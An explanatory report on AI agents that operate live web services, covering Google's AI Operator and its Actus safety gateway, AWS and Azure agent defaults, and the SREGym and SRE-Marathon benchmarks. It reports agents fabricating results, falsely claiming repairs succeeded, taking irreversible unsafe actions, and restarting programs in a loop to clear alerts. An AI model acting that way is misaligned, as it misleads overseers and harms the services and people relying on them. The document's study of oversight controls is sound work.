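# AI agents running websites, build pipelines and databases without routine human intervention: reliability, incidents and human checks

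## What it means to leave a website, its pipeline and its database to an AI

A website that takes bookings or orders needs attention for as long as it runs, because programmers change its code, disks fill up and payment providers slow down. Companies employ engineers to watch for such trouble and fix it, and some now give part of that work to an operating agent, an AI model with tools that observes a running service, decides what to do and changes it. Unlike an assistant that drafts advice for an engineer, an operating agent has write authority, the permission to change the live system rather than only read its state. Published examples are still few. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found write authority in only two of the 22 language-model systems they audited.

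A site runs without routine intervention when nobody has to approve deployments, answer alerts or do anything else to keep it running normally. Whether an owner can leave a site to run this way depends on how often it breaks and, at least as much, on whether anybody notices when it does.

### One code change, from commit to guest

A small company might rent out holiday cottages through its own booking site. A code repository stores the site's code and all its past versions. A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and deploys each code change, a process engineers call continuous integration and deployment (CI/CD). A managed database holds the guest, booking and payment records. A cloud provider runs the database's servers, backups and upgrades, and the company controls the database through an API, an interface for programs. An edge network, with servers in many cities, keeps copies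 of the pages close to visitors and receives changes within seconds.

The company decides to take 10% off stays of a week or more. A person or an agent writes the code and commits it, which records it in the repository. Every step after that, until guests see the lower price, needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the next machine checks before accepting the request.

| Step | What happens | Credential | What the same credential could damage |
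|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The author records the new pricing code | Write access to the repository | Any file in the program, including the tests |
| Test and package | The pipeline fetches the code, runs the tests and builds a package | Read access to the repository, and a token for the package store | The package that every server installs |
| Change the database | A script adds a discount column to the bookings table | A database login that can alter tables | Every booking and guest record |
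| Deploy | The pipeline replaces the program on the servers | A deployment key from the cloud provider | The servers and, if the key is broad, the database and its backups |
| Refresh the edge | The pipeline makes the edge network drop its old price pages | An API token for the edge network | Routing and security settings for all visitors |

None of these steps needs a person once the commit exists. An agent that carries a change through to guests must therefore hold all the credentials or command a pipeline that holds them. The last column of the table gives its blast radius, which is everything that one action or fault can damage. The cloud provider's API checks the token but cannot check the reason for the request. In *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper on site reliability engineering (the company's discipline of keeping large services running), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues rule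 out agents that work with their developers' standing credentials. They want each agent to have its own identity and to receive access on demand for each task. On the booking site, the agent that edits the pricing code would then hold no key that can delete the database.

### The loop, and how it differs from a rule

An operating agent works in a loop: observe, diagnose, act, verify. Suppose the booking page takes nine seconds to load on Saturday morning. The agent reads the response times and error messages (observe). It finds a slow database query that first appeared with the discount code, and works out that the new column has no index, so the database reads every row (diagnose). It returns the code to the earlier working version, which is called a rollback (act). Then it measures the loading time again and, if the page is still slow, restarts the loop (verify).

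Zhao and colleagues model the choice at each turn $t$ as a decision $d_t$ drawn from a policy $\pi$, so the same situation can lead to different decisions. The policy's inputs are the candidate causes so far, everything observed up to now, the map of which component depends on which, operational knowledge such as past incidents, the available tools and the permissions. A decision can be a query, a test, an action, a handover to a person or a stop. Any action must come from the set that the agent may take without a new human decision, and that set does not grow even if further evidence makes the agent surer of its diagnosis.

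The booking site also has plenty of fixed automation, which runs the same rule each time. One rule might add a server whenever processor load stays above 80% for five minutes, whether the load comes from holidaymakers or a bug. An engineer can read the rule beforehand and know what it will do. An agent that receives the same alert may add a server on Monday and roll back a release on Tuesday, because the evidence differed or because the model's output varied. The agent can therefore handle problems that no rule covers, but nobody can list its actions in advance. A bad rule can reach every edge server as fast as an agent's bad decision, so speed and reach do not distinguish the two.

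An agent's decisions depend on the accuracy of what its tools return. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server, and set up a tool fault in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents admitted failure in 78% of runs when the system refused access with a "permission denied" error, but they fabricated an answer in 38% of runs when a tool returned partial data that looked complete. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.1, which is now old, so the overall rates may not hold for the strongest current agents. But DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least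 overall, still did so in 27% of its runs with partial data.

An agent's work has to be verified by something outside its own reasoning. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software-engineering tasks, agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error trace caught what they had missed. Agents that operated ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, because they lacked such feedback. The booking site partly resembles both environments, since its code has tests but its live database has no test that fails when a guest pays the wrong amount. A finished task also doesn't prove that the agent did nothing else. The paper reports 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and in one of them an agent deleted the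 packages installed in its environment.

The ambition is older than language models. In 2001 IBM began a programme on autonomic computing, which aimed to build systems that would manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. Its standard design split the work into monitoring, analysis, planning and execution around a shared store of knowledge, which is close to the loop above. For a long time, tools did less than this in practice. Zhao and colleagues describe early tools that turned measurements into anomaly scores for an operator to act on, then tools that traced a fault through the dependency map but still followed the same steps for every incident. Language models made it practical to choose each observation based on the last. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024) returned to IBM's idea and used several language-model agents to manage Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop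 built from small separate services. It describes itself as the first research to try this.

### What stays with people

"No routine intervention" means that people don't step in during normal operation. They still decide that the booking site must never sell the same night twice and that guests' addresses are private, and they answer to the guests when something goes wrong. Google's scale of autonomy runs from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where automation does everything, but Google's white paper still includes a "Red Button" that lets engineers halt all agent actions at once. At the most autonomous level that Zhao and colleagues define, a person still sets the policy and reviews the exceptions.

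Some emergency decisions depend more on ownership than on skill. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance on security incidents from the US standards institute NIST, notes that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority to shut down or rebuild critical services. If the guest list leaks, an agent can fix the flaw that exposed it, but the owner should decide whether to take the site offline on the busiest weekend of the year.

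People who intervene only in emergencies get little practice, and Google's publications give conflicting advice about this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents act. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, in *Incident Management Guide*, recommend regular exercises so that people on call can still diagnose and repair failures. The exercises, which are the older advice, look safer for a company the size of the booking site, which may have only one person who could rebuild the database.

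### Incidents, and the signals that reveal them

Zhao and colleagues distinguish four words that people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is a condition that can produce wrong behaviour, such as the missing index. An error is the wrong internal state that results, here a growing queue of database queries. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from its specification, as when the booking page times out. An incident is the period in which the service violates, or credibly threatens, an operational objective.

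They divide the handling of an incident into six stages. Detection establishes that something is abnormal, and triage groups the related alerts (slow pages, abandoned checkouts) and gives them an owner. Localisation narrows the search to the database, and diagnosis explains what went wrong there. Mitigation ends the harm to users, whether or not it removes the cause. Restarting the database would clear the queue for an hour but leave the fault in place, whereas the rollback removes the query that needed the index. Learning turns the episode into a new test or alarm. Other guides divide the process differently. *Anatomy of an Incident*, by Sachto, Walcer and Yang, lists preparedness, response, mitigation and recovery, while NIST's current model has detection, response and recovery, with lessons feeding back throughout. NIST's previous model was a cycle that ended in a review. Nelson and colleagues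 explain that this suited a time when incidents were rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

All these schemes can respond to a problem only after it is detected, and detection relies on telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies common tools for collecting such data, distinguishes three kinds. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as the share of requests that fail. Logs are timestamped messages, such as "payment 4417 accepted, 13:26:23". A trace follows a single request through the edge network, the program and the database, and shows how long each part took.

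Engineers also set targets for what the telemetry measures. A service level indicator measures some aspect of the service, preferably as users experience it, and a service-level objective (SLO) states how good that measurement should be. If the SLO for the booking site is 99.9% availability over 30 days, the site may be unavailable for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) calls this allowance the error budget and compares it to a household budget, which one may spend.

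Minutes of downtime are a poor measure when a service fails for some users and works for others. Some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up, so Google mostly counts requests instead, as its *Embracing Risk* explains. If a service receives a million requests in four weeks, the 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors, which is its error budget. Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that exceeds this budget stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The policy restricts changes because they cause roughly 70% of the outages it covers. An owner could apply the same rule to an AI agent operating the service and suspend its authority to deploy new features once the budget is used up.

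An error budget counts only what the software records as an error. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to load some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Both might produce the same number of faulty responses, but the leak could justify taking the whole service down. A server that delivers the wrong person's contacts will also normally log the request as successful. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add the black shoes a customer selects to the cart.

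### Silent failure

A service is failing silently as long as what it delivers, the data it stores or the access it grants differs from what its owner specified, while every monitored signal looks normal, however finely the signal is broken down. Users' complaints count as a signal if a person or program reads them. A loud failure is one that monitoring or users notice at once, such as an outage. The same bug can therefore be silent at one company and loud at another that checks for it.

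A latent fault does not meet the definition because it has not yet produced a wrong output. For example, the booking site might contain code that will sell the same night twice when the clocks go back in October. In June every booking is correct, so monitoring the bookings won't reveal the fault, though a test or a careful reading of the code could.

A partial outage can look like a silent failure to the company running the site. If one edge location breaks and visitors from Portugal get error pages, they notice immediately, but if they make up 0.05% of the traffic, the site still meets its 99.9% target and no alarm goes off. The errors are in the log, however, and splitting the error rate by country reveals them. This doesn't work for a silent failure, because the telemetry has recorded every wrong response as a success.

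An agent may report that it has repaired a service while an alarm shows that the service is still failing. Such a false report contributes to a silent failure when it is the only signal that anyone monitors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Of the 1,730 that failed, 36% ended with the agent claiming success, for example that a refund had gone through, while the database showed otherwise. These made up about 6% of all conversations. The share was 45% of failures for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that a single such domain cannot prove that the independent check made the difference. In a separate set of coding-agent runs with older models, agents declared success in 76% of the failures where they gave a verdict.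 The booking site should therefore count a refund as paid when the payment record shows it.

Three cases on the booking site illustrate the definition. In one, the new code applies the 10% discount on the price page and again at checkout, so guests pay 81% of the full price instead of 90%. Pages load, payments succeed, and a guest who is undercharged $90 on a $1,000 stay has little reason to report it. This silent failure costs the company money on every long booking until somebody compares the payments with the price list.

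In another case, an agent repairs a slow page by loosening a database permission, and any stranger who finds the right address can now read every booking. The failure begins when the new permission goes live, because access is part of what the service provides and the owner specified who should have it. Calling it a latent fault until a stranger reads the bookings would also be impractical, because the owner would struggle to tell when that had happened. Copying the bookings leaves the originals intact, and the log shows only ordinary successful reads.

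The nightly backup is harder to classify. Since a password change three weeks ago, the job has written an empty file every night and reported success. For the website this is a latent fault, because guests still get correct bookings, but for the backup job, which is meant to produce a copy that somebody can restore, it has been a silent failure since the first night. The classification depends on which service the owner has written a specification for. An owner who has specified only the website has no reason to check the backups until the database is lost.

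## Google's AI Operator: autonomous repair behind a safety gateway

Google lets an AI agent called AI Operator change some of the systems that run its own services. The agent is the first to respond when an alert fires, and it repairs minor incidents without human approval. It has no direct access to the machines. Every change it proposes goes to a separate program called Actus, which can refuse the change or pass it to an engineer for approval. This is Google's own account, from a white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* gives the paper's publication date as 28 May 2026.

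### Five levels of autonomy

Google's automation scale divides incident handling into five functions and shows which ones are automated. The last, self-direction, means planning and adjusting a series of repairs when a single repair is not enough.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve a repair | Carry it out | Self-direct | Condition for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person | None |
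| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Tools for monitoring and investigation exist, and engineers use them |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person | The system proposes correct actions reliably and has a safe way to execute them |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person | High precision in specific, well-defined scenarios, and robust safety controls |
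| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | The system can resolve changing situations from start to finish, in several steps |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call L0 wholly manual, although their table lists monitoring as automated at that level. The step from L2 to L3 matters most, because from L3 up a change takes effect before any person has seen it. They allow this step only for narrow scenarios, and only after an agent has shown sustained, statistically significant success against repairs that human experts verified. An agent might therefore restart stuck tasks on its own but still need approval to move traffic. They treat L2 as a short stage for building trust, and as the level an agent falls back to when a safety check fails.

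They publish no success rate that an agent must reach, but a strict one would take many cases to verify. If an agent handles $n$ independent cases without a mistake, its true error rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing an error rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 flawless cases of the same kind. Google has enough incidents to collect them, but the booking site, with one incident a month, would need 25 years.

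### One alert, from alarm to repair

Suppose a photo service at Google starts returning errors in one cell, which is a group of machines. Engineers can "drain" a cell by telling the load balancer to send its traffic elsewhere. When an alert fires, and before an engineer sees it, a set of read-only agents called AI Alert spends about two minutes gathering information about recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and links each finding to its source.

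AI Operator can use that material, and it starts several investigations in parallel. One might compare the error rates of different cells while another reads the logs of the failing program. It draws on examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, and it can start further agents for deeper analysis. Google keeps the text the model handles at each step as short as possible, because a model can lose track or invent facts over a long investigation. The engineer on call can follow the reasoning on a screen and comment on any step.

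After settling on a cause, AI Operator chooses a mitigation using playbooks, monitoring results and written instructions for particular repairs. For minor incidents, it works at L3 and has the repair carried out without approval. For critical operations, it works at L2, and an engineer must review and accept the repair first. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not define "minor", but they name local capacity shortages and known, short-lived task failures as routine cases they want to automate.

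After the repair, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert has cleared, it stops. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation is outside its permitted limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts its full investigation in the incident record so the engineer does not have to start over.

The alert therefore determines when AI Operator starts and when it stops. If a repair ended the errors by showing users an empty album, an alert on the error rate would clear, and only a separate check of the albums' contents would reveal the damage.

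### The gateway

Actus stands between a proposed repair and the machines. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call it the Actuation Agent, but they describe its safety boundaries as deterministic, so the same request in the same situation gets the same answer. A request passes through these steps:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of permitted repair tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, and filters the list for the situation. The agent cannot run a script of its own.
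2. The agent submits the action it wants. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the effects of the plan without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support this, so that software and human reviewers can see the blast radius beforehand.
4. Actus checks that the action targets an open incident. An agent that decided on a quiet afternoon to tidy up some idle servers would fail this check.
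5. Actus looks for other actions already under way, because two agents that each drain a cell could together remove more capacity than the service can spare.
6. Google's risk assessment takes account of releases in progress, the remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day. Draining a cell may be harmless at night and dangerous at a regional peak. If the risk is too high or the system looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
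7. After the action, Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether the repair succeeded.

Engineers can use the "Red Button", an emergency stop, to pause all actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 for every agent at once. Agents without L3 can still investigate and propose repairs. A person has to notice the trouble before pressing the button, so Google also wants rate limits for each agent and automatic circuit breakers, which cut off an agent that is stuck in a loop or consuming too many resources. In a companion article, Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the white paper, require a manual or automated backup to do each agent's work if it is stopped. They see no need to replace conventional automation that already works.

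The separation limits damage even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, the photo service might run in five cells, each receiving 70,000 requests a second with capacity for 100,000. A bug in a new release affects all five, but the first alert comes from cell A, and AI Operator wrongly diagnoses a hardware fault there. It requests to drain cell A. Actus allows this because the other four cells would each receive 87,500 requests a second, which is within their capacity. The errors continue, and the agent makes the same mistake with cell B. Actus blocks the second request because the remaining three cells would each receive about 117,000. Users are still affected by the bug, but the agent has not turned it into a total outage, as it could have with direct control of the load balancer.

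Actus uses only the traffic and capacity figures for this decision, so an error in the agent's reasoning does not affect the check. Engineers can test the check in advance, and it stays the same when Google replaces the model. It also applies to human callers, who misdiagnose incidents too. Google wants the underlying tools to meet the same standard, so that no tool can take down production on its own, whoever uses it. No comparable safeguard limits the cloud token in the booking site's pipeline.

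But a safety check cannot establish that a repair is correct. A useless repair within the limits still wastes time during an outage. The checks also miss harm that they do not measure. For example, a rollback to a version that miscalculates prices needs no extra capacity, and an open incident may justify it.

### Testing the agent every night

Google needs to know how often the agent chooses the right repair before deciding which scenarios deserve L3, and measuring that requires a set of correct answers. A system called IRM-Analyzer takes the chat messages, incident notes and typed commands from engineers' repairs and assembles them into a timeline of what the engineers did and which explanations they considered.

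Google sorts the resulting answers by quality into bronze, silver and gold data. Automatic labelling rules produce the bronze data, and human experts verify the gold data. Programs also produce the silver data, but Google calibrates them against the gold data and sets a minimum quality. Wrong labels distort an agent's measured precision, the share of its proposed repairs that are correct. If an agent proposes repairs for 1,000 incidents and gets 950 right, but one label in ten is wrong at random, about 95 of the correct repairs will count as mistakes, and the measured precision will be about 85.5% instead of 95%. The measured precision can also be too high if the labelling program and the agent make the same mistakes. Google estimates how far off the measurement is by having experts review a varied sample of incidents.

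Every night, automated tests run the agents on recent real incidents. A language model grades the reasoning and the choice of tools against expert examples. Fixed code, rather than a language model, scores the final repair and accepts only an exact match. If the right answer was to roll back a particular program to a particular version, the agent must name both the program and the version to get any credit for the repair.

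The tests have two weaknesses. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a description of the repair, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. This yields gold data with little effort, but if a tired engineer accepts a wrong suggestion, it is recorded as "human-verified". The tests also compare the agent's choice with what engineers did in the past, so they can't show what a different choice would have done to the live system.

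### Detectr: finding outages through complaints

AI Operator depends on alerts, and engineers tend to write alerts for failures that have already happened. Google has tried to catch more kinds of failure with anomaly detection, which raises an alert when a measurement departs from its usual pattern rather than when it crosses a fixed threshold. This helps with cloud products that customers use in very different ways. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues concede that unusual measurements often have nothing to do with harm to users; the launch of a popular feature, for example, can look like a fault.

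Detectr looks for signs of outages in social media posts, support requests and product forums. With help from Gemini, Google's language model, it first removes irrelevant messages, then groups reports that seem to describe the same problem, discards noisy groups and writes a structured report for the responsible team. Writing a complaint takes effort, so a sudden cluster of complaints is fairly good evidence that something is wrong.

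Teams at Google Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use Detectr. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it was the main way the right team learned of many outages, and reduced their impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They do not say how many outages that total covers or how many false reports Detectr produced.

Detectr can reveal a silent failure only if users notice it and complain. Guests would be unlikely to do that about the booking site's double discount or its exposed bookings. Clustering also needs many users, and the booking site might receive just one email from a puzzled guest, which its owner would have to read and take seriously.

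### What Google's numbers measure

Google judges its incident tools mainly by mean time to mitigate, the average time until the harm to users ends. Google explains in an article about its command-line tools that this measure matters because each minute of degraded service uses up error budget.

Two of the white paper's results use this measure. Incident Hypothesis gives the engineer on call one likely cause and suggests how to verify it. Google compared results with and without the tool in an A/B test and found a 10% reduction, which would shorten an average mitigation time of an hour to 54 minutes. Investigation Dashboards gather the relevant charts, logs and past incidents on one page and run automatic checks, drawing on more than a hundred that product teams have built. They cut the time by roughly 44%, which would shorten an hour to about 34 minutes, but only for the incidents they support.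 Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not mention an A/B test for the dashboards, so easier incidents may account for part of the difference. They also report that machine learning increased the dashboards' findings by 195%, but this figure does not measure how many of the extra findings were useful.

Both percentages measure help to human engineers, not how well AI Operator repairs a service by itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents, and they show one example in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. A language model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. Their paper is good evidence of how Google contains an agent's mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence of how often those mistakes happen. It gives no error rate for autonomous mitigation, and it doesn't report how many repairs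 AI Operator made without approval or how often it made an incident worse.

### Why rollback gets harder

A rollback discards every change made since the version it restores. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change). They expect it to become serious as coding agents multiply the number of changes, with some organisations aiming for up to four times their earlier output.

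A rollback undoes more later changes when a company deploys faster or takes longer to notice a fault. If the company deploys $r$ changes an hour and notices the fault after $t$ hours, a rollback removes about $r \times t$ other changes. Suppose the booking site discovers its double discount after three days. At one change a day, the owner would lose about three later changes. If agents deployed five changes an hour around the clock, the owner would lose 360, and one of them might be a security patch. A full rollback is least likely to be practical for silent failures, because they can last for weeks.

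Google's preferred alternative is the feature flag, a setting that switches off one part of the program without replacing the rest. The owner could disable the discount and keep the other 360 changes, but only if someone had already built the switch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also want AI to "fix forward" by writing and deploying a small patch. This preserves later work, but it adds new code to a service that is already malfunctioning, and they give no figures on how often such patches succeed. None of these methods corrects the bookings guests have already made at the wrong price.

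New versions should reach users gradually, with automated checks that keep pace with the releases, and the agent that writes the code should not also write its tests. These measures would catch more faults before a rollback becomes necessary.

### What AWS and Azure allow by default

Companies without Google's engineering staff can buy an operating agent from their cloud provider, and its default settings largely determine how much authority they give it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's security documentation, the agent's own tools can open tickets and support cases but cannot change anything else in a customer's account.

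AWS relaxed this limit on 25 August. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions", which are operations that a user explicitly requests. Read-only actions are on by default, but a customer must enable any that create or modify something. The agent therefore starts at L1 on Google's scale and moves to L2 if the customer enables changes.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) enabled these operations and tested the controls. To enable them, a customer registers a role (a set of permissions) and turns on a setting. AWS's ready-made *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) excludes little beyond services for identities, credentials and accounts, but it sets only the maximum permissions. A person must approve each change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials for that operation on those resources alone.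 The operation must also be on AWS's list of supported actions. The agent will not delete servers, storage or database tables, even if the operator approves, or alter the boundaries that limit its own permissions.

Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In one test, he removed a firewall rule that let the application reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but could not carry it out because restoring the rule was not on the list. In the other, a network route was missing. He approved the repair, the agent added the route and the application recovered. Two staged faults can show that the controls work as described, but not how often the agent's diagnoses are right. Tools that customers connect to the agent themselves may lack AWS's protections, so AWS advises giving them read-only permissions.

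MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS launched Ops Agent in December 2026 and presents it as the next evolution of DevOps Agent. The defaults described here are DevOps Agent's at the end of October.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent reaches L3 more easily. Microsoft's *Run Modes* distinguishes Review, in which the agent waits for an administrator's approval, from Autonomous, in which it acts first and reports afterwards. A new agent starts in Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous, and their setting overrides the agent's. An owner who creates a response plan without changing the default may therefore wrongly expect the agent to ask first. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but the owner has to select it for each plan.

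Even Review requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate rules for those tools.

Permissions form a second barrier. If Microsoft's agent has read-only access, it must ask an administrator for authorisation before it changes anything, even during an autonomous response. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, an agent with wider permissions can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, whereas AWS restricts its agent to a list of commands.

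Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals in Review for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they always approve. This is a much weaker test than Google's comparison with expert-verified repairs. A small site might see eight proposals in that time. Even if all eight were correct, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. An owner's approval also does not prove that a proposal was correct.

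## SRE-Marathon: agents in charge of a live system under continuous faults

Google has not published how often AI Operator's repairs succeed. The best public figures on repair success come from benchmarks, in which researchers deliberately break a demonstration system and record whether an agent repairs it. Most benchmarks present one fault at a time, and the better agents now repair about three quarters of these faults. In SRE-Marathon, a benchmark from September 2026, an agent is in charge of a running web application for an hour and a half while new faults keep arriving. In the main comparison of ten methods, none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, on average, while the faults were active.

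### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 repair problems for agents. Each problem runs a demonstration application on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and then breaks something, such as a network port or a disk. The agent has 30 minutes, during which it can read metrics, logs and traces and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against nine yes-or-no questions. Then it submits its repair, and a program checks whether the system is healthy again.

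Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed 72.6% of the failures correctly. Stratus, a research agent built for this kind of work, repaired 78.5%, partly because it can undo a failed repair and try another. Claude Code had the highest share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a working repair, at 60.7%.

A working repair does not prove that the agent understood the fault. Stratus still repaired the system in 62% of the cases it misdiagnosed. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it saw that the failure persisted and kept trying. Clark and colleagues also found that an agent could pass eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, by restarting programs in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

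When Clark and colleagues repeated the tests with brief, harmless disturbances in the background, Claude Code's correct diagnoses dropped to 62.6%. The agents tended to pursue the first oddity they found, even if it was harmless. On 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault 28.2% of the time, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from those benchmarks. In one of the 13, a disk returned occasional read errors, but Stratus and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application every time and never proposed examining the disk.

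Even a hard problem of this kind gives the agent advantages it would not have on the booking site. The agent knows that something is wrong because it has received a task. There is nearly always only one fault to find, and any damage the agent does disappears when the researchers reset the system. A reset also allows several attempts at the same problem. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent solved 66.3% of the tasks in another benchmark, but it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On a live site, a later success would not make up for a first attempt that deleted the bookings table.

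### Ninety minutes on call

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these advantages. It uses three demonstration applications: a shop with 11 services (Online Boutique), another shop with 20 (Astronomy Shop), and a booking system with 41 (Train Ticket). Simulated customers use the application throughout the run. About sixty faults arrive in the first hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and no new ones arrive in the last half hour. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has noticed it.

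Some faults are direct disturbances, such as a cut network connection or an exhausted processor, and others are code and configuration changes. Tian and colleagues wrote the faulty code changes by hand as plausible improvements that each contained a defect, and released them through the build pipeline. Each code change passed the service's unit tests and its lint checks, which scan source code for common mistakes. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects anything under a dollar. The mix of fault types follows a study of severe incidents at one large cloud provider, where code bugs were the largest group at 27%.

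A code or configuration fault could enter the catalogue only if it produced at least four server errors a minute, ten new error messages a minute in the logs, or a restart. The booking site's double discount would not qualify, because the site's pages load and its payments succeed. SRE-Marathon therefore measures how agents handle failures that leave traces in the telemetry, and does not test whether they would find failures that leave none.

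SRE-Marathon does not tell the agent when a fault begins. Every 120 seconds, the benchmark starts the agent with all alerts so far and the notes the agent saved earlier, and cuts it off after 110 seconds. A 90-minute run has 45 such turns, and each fault is active for two to six of them. Forty-four fixed rules raise the alerts but do not group them, so the agent must work out which alerts share a cause. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

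The agent can read the telemetry and the source code. It can also restart, scale, reconfigure or roll back a service, or write and deploy a patch. As at Google, its actions pass through a layer of fixed checks that limits the number of changes per turn and blocks forbidden operations.

### How the score works

Tian and colleagues score each run from its recordings, without a language model as judge:

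$$\text{Score} = 100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{a_f + a_f b_f + a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

$F$ is the set of all injected faults. For a fault $f$, $a_f$ is 1 if the agent reported an incident that matches the fault and contains at least one of its alerts (correlation). $b_f$ is 1 if the agent named exactly the right service and the right faulty component (location). $c_f$ is 1 if the agent's own action ended the fault while it was active and the symptoms did not return (repair). Because the terms are multiplied, each step counts only if the earlier ones succeeded, so a lucky repair without a diagnosis adds nothing to the score. The term $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole application, which halves the score. No agent attempted one.

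ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built for the benchmark, shows how far correlation alone can carry a score. With one of the two models they tested, it correlated 76.8% of the faults and located and repaired none. Its score is therefore

$$100 \times \frac{0.768 + 0 + 0}{3} = 25.6.$$

These points came from fixed code inside ORBIT, which sorts the alerts into incidents and files the result before the language model starts work. An agent that sorted every alert correctly but took no action on the system would score 33.3.

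### Rules did better than reasoning

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine use a language model, and each of those ran twice on each of the three applications, once with Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. All methods faced the same faults in the same order. The table gives selected results, averaged over the applications.

| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Harm to users (no action = 100%) | Score |
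|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 84.5% | 31.3 |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
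| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

Runbook came second without using a language model. It is a fixed table that assigns one action to each kind of alert, such as a rollback when the error rate rises or a restart when a program crashes. It also repaired the largest share of faults, 2.4% compared with Codex's 2.3%, but that is only about four of roughly 180 faults, so the difference is too small to be meaningful.

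The winner, Keep-agent, also uses fixed rules. They group the alerts by the service they name, and a language model then makes a single plan per turn with a diagnosis and a repair for each incident. RAG gives the model the same instructions and telemetry but lets it group the alerts itself, so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment on the rules. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent scored 41.3 and RAG scored 23.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the scores were 31.3 and 8.2.

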